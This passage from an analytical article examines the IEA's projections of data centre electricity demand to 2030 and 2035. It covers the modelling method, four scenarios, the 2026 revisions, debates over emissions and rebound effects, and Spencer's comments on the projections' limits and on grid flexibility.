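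4. They multiply the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole building's electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Most of the difference is cooling. In 2024 PUE averaged 1.14 in hyperscale data centres, 1.92 in enterprise ones and 1.41 overall.
5. They add up the results for each region and type of data centre.

A server that draws 1,000 watts at full load and 350 when idle averages 350 + 0.4 × 650 = 610 watts at 40% utilisation. A PUE of 1.41 raises that to 860 watts, or about 7.5 megawatt-hours a year, so a million of these servers would use 7.5 TWh. Halving their utilisation would cut this by only about a fifth, because each server draws 350 watts even when idle.

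The model puts data centres' electricity use in 2024 at 415 TWh, about 1.5% of the world total. The world's data centres had 97 GW of installed equipment and used 49% of that capacity on average, so multiplying installed gigawatts by the hours in a year gives about twice the true consumption.

Counting shipments has a big advantage over counting announced data centres, because factories can make only a limited number of chips, while developers can announce any number of data centres. But the modellers applied American estimates of server lifetimes and utilisation rates to the whole world. This matters most for China, which accounts for a quarter of the total and where data are poor.

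### The projection and its four cases

The 945 TWh projected for 2030 comes from the Base Case, the central projection, and is just under 3% of the world's electricity. The number of servers grows by more than 60%, with about a third of that growth due to operators keeping them longer. Power per server also rises sharply. A server with eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, can draw more than 10 kilowatts, while one with two accelerators draws less than 2 kilowatts. Electricity use by accelerated servers grows by 30% a year and accounts for almost half of the total increase. Better cooling saves about 90 TWh.

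The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth. Renewables supply about half of the additional electricity, and natural gas supplies much of the rest, especially in the United States. The IEA estimated that grid problems could delay around 20% of planned data centres.

Three other cases change the assumptions:

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
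| Base | Shipments follow industry projections and efficiency keeps improving | 945 | about 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, chips are plentiful, and developers build where power is available or generate their own | 1,264 | 1,719 |
| High Efficiency | Demand for computing matches the Base Case, but software, chips and buildings use less energy | 792 | 972 |
| Headwinds | AI companies struggle to make money, investors pull back, and shortages delay construction | 669 | 707 |

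The report calls its 2035 figures exploratory, and the highest is 2.4 times the lowest. A range that wide is of little help to a planner deciding on a transmission line that takes eight years to build.

The High Efficiency Case is the least convincing. In the report's data, enterprise data centres' electricity use falls from 106 TWh in 2024 to 10 TWh in 2030, whereas in the Base Case it doubles. Companies would have to close nearly all their own data centres within six years. Other types of data centre use slightly more electricity than in the Base Case, presumably because they take over the work.

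So far the Base Case looks slightly low. Going from 415 to 945 TWh in six years takes growth of 14.7% a year. Steady growth at that rate would have brought demand to 476 TWh in 2025, but it grew by 17%, to about 485 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes this as "in line" with the agency's projections, which is fair for a gap of about 10 TWh. But if demand kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach roughly 1,060 TWh in 2030.

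The 485 TWh figure is itself an IEA estimate, so it is a weak test of an IEA projection. Company reports are more independent. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 20% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, although the IEA had to infer Amazon's figure from its water use. *Energy and AI* puts growth in hyperscale consumption that year at only 12%. The comparison is inexact because these four companies also rent space in other firms' buildings, but it also suggests that the model's figures are too low.

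### The 2026 report

A year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raised the central projection for 2030 from 945 to 950 TWh. A former US State Department official who had peer-reviewed the first report took the small change as a sign that the AI boom was holding steady (currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*). That reading is incomplete, because the new projection combines two large changes with opposite effects.

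The leading data centre companies planned to spend about $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than the year before and more than the whole US energy sector invests in a year. This spending would use up nearly all the cash their businesses generate, so they were turning to lenders. Data centre growth now depends partly on whether investors keep believing in AI.

The other was a set of shortages. Transformers took two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and grid connections in many places five to ten. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, which the authors expected to stay scarce until at least late 2027. Analysts estimated that until then, memory factories could make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The authors concluded that the Lift-Off Case had become less likely before 2030, but that demand could exceed their projections afterwards, once new factories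 and power lines were ready.

They also explained why developers' plans are a poor guide to demand. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked for 63 GW by December 2024. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 GW. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, so those projects can't all be real.

Electricity use is growing much faster at AI-focused data centres than at others. It rose by 50% in 2025, and in the Base Case it more than triples by 2030, to about 465 TWh. It is growing even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query.

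AI could also raise energy demand indirectly by making the economy grow faster. The authors estimate this effect at 1–4% of world energy demand in 2035, a narrow range given how much economists disagree about AI and growth. They reasoned that the gains would go mostly to office work and rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little energy use. That assumption would not hold if there were a boom in robots and factories.

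They argued that data centres can push electricity prices up or down. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large and steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more sales. Where capacity is tight, the grid needs new plants and lines, and regulators decide who pays for them. If a data centre then uses less power than its developer asked for, other customers may have to cover the cost.

The agency raised its projection again in November 2026. In its Stated Policies Scenario, data centres now use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Reaching that level would require growth of 15.6% a year from 2025, still slower than the growth in 2025 itself. The projection comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, not from the two reports that Spencer and Singh coordinated.

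### Could AI cut emissions?

The most disputable claim in *Energy and AI*, made in its summary, is that fears of AI accelerating climate change "appear overstated". Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. By 2035 this rises to 300 million in the Base Case and 500 million in the Lift-Off Case. The report also estimates that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI tools, they would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Most of these tools are mundane, such as software that plans lorry routes or adjusts a building's heating. The saving is nearly five times what data centres emit in the Base Case, but only about 4% of all energy emissions.

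Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford had already published the main objection to sums of this kind in a 2025 paper on AI's rebound effects. When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, so people use more of it, and the extra use reduces the saving. If self-driving cars burn 20% less fuel per kilometre but people travel 25% further in them, total fuel use stays the same. If people travel even further, the efficiency gain increases total fuel use, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

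The IEA cited the paper and accepted the point. It added that self-driving cars might draw passengers away from public transport and that AI might make oil cheaper to produce. It calculated that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit. It included a low and a high rebound effect in its analysis but did not estimate an upper limit, which it considered too uncertain. It also warned that nothing currently under way would bring about such wide adoption. Luccioni was one of the outside experts who reviewed drafts of both reports, though reviewers don't necessarily agree with what they review.

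This answer is honest, but it undercuts the summary. The 300 million tonnes are projected emissions from data centres, while the 1.4 billion are emissions that other people could avoid by doing things they are not on course to do. Without an upper limit on rebound effects, nobody can tell whether AI would lower emissions on balance. The report does show, more narrowly, that data centres' own electricity will cause only a small share of the world's emissions.

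The 2026 report did not strengthen the optimistic case. It raised data centres' projected emissions in 2035 to around 350 million tonnes. The energy sector was still slow to adopt AI, and companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* used the agency's figures to point out that policies promoting AI in the sector covered less than half of the world's energy demand.

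### Spencer on the limits of the projections

In December 2025 Spencer spoke at Watt Matters in AI, a conference in Eindhoven, where he was blunter about the model's weaknesses than he and Singh had been in print. Bart reported that he ended with a slide that read "activity × intensity = energy consumption". Spencer had used the same kind of arithmetic for China's emissions in 2016. It works well for steel, where analysts can multiply the tonnes produced by the energy needed per tonne. Spencer said energy analysts know neither number for computing. They can't say how much computing society will want, or how quickly chips and AI models will become more efficient.

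If the energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they must have done about 15 times as much work. Yet the main AI companies reported only three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Each user may have asked for far more, or the tenfold gain may not apply to all the machines in use, and these two explanations would lead to very different forecasts.

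The IEA avoids this problem by counting servers, but that works only for as long as manufacturers' plans are known, which is why Spencer called the projections "necessarily short-term". He called the Lift-Off Case "less probable" and said the High Efficiency Case had been "essentially impossible to calibrate", which fits its implausible figures for enterprise data centres. Lead authors don't usually say this about one of their own report's four cases, and the High Efficiency Case is probably best read as an illustration.

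Spencer was more worried by how little the energy industry understood about computing than by claims that AI would consume all the world's energy, which he did not believe. He asked the computer scientists in the audience to help. He was also struck by the projection that by 2030 American data centres will use more electricity than the country's steel, cement, chemical, aluminium and other energy-intensive industries combined. "Every time I repeat it, I don't quite believe it," he said.

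Spencer talked more about solutions in an interview with the Northern Irish magazine agendaNi (*AI and global structural demand*). He said that if data centres could shift their electricity use in 1% of the hours in a year, the European Union could in theory connect three times more data centre capacity than projected. He did not discuss AI safety in this interview or in Eindhoven.

This is because engineers size a grid for its busiest hours. Suppose a grid can deliver 100 GW. Other customers need 95 GW during the busiest 88 hours of the year (1% of the time) and at most 85 GW the rest of the time. The grid has room for 5 GW of data centres that run constantly. If the data centres can cut their demand by 10 GW during those 88 hours, the grid has room for 15 GW.

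Spencer acknowledged that this would be expensive, because the equipment costs so much that owners want it running all the time. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is $8,000–10,000 a year, of which 88 idle hours would waste roughly $90. That seems small compared with waiting several years for a connection, although the lost business could cost much more.

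He therefore ranked pausing the computing itself as the hardest option. Cooling is easier to shift, for example by storing cold in advance. He also suggested that data centres could generate some or all of their own power, or that governments could require them to contract for power plants that run on demand. But according to the 2026 report, a data centre relying on its own gas plants would need an estimated 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, partly because AI computing can make its load swing by more than half its capacity within a second. Gas turbines also take about five years to arrive, so building its own plants might be no faster than waiting for the grid.
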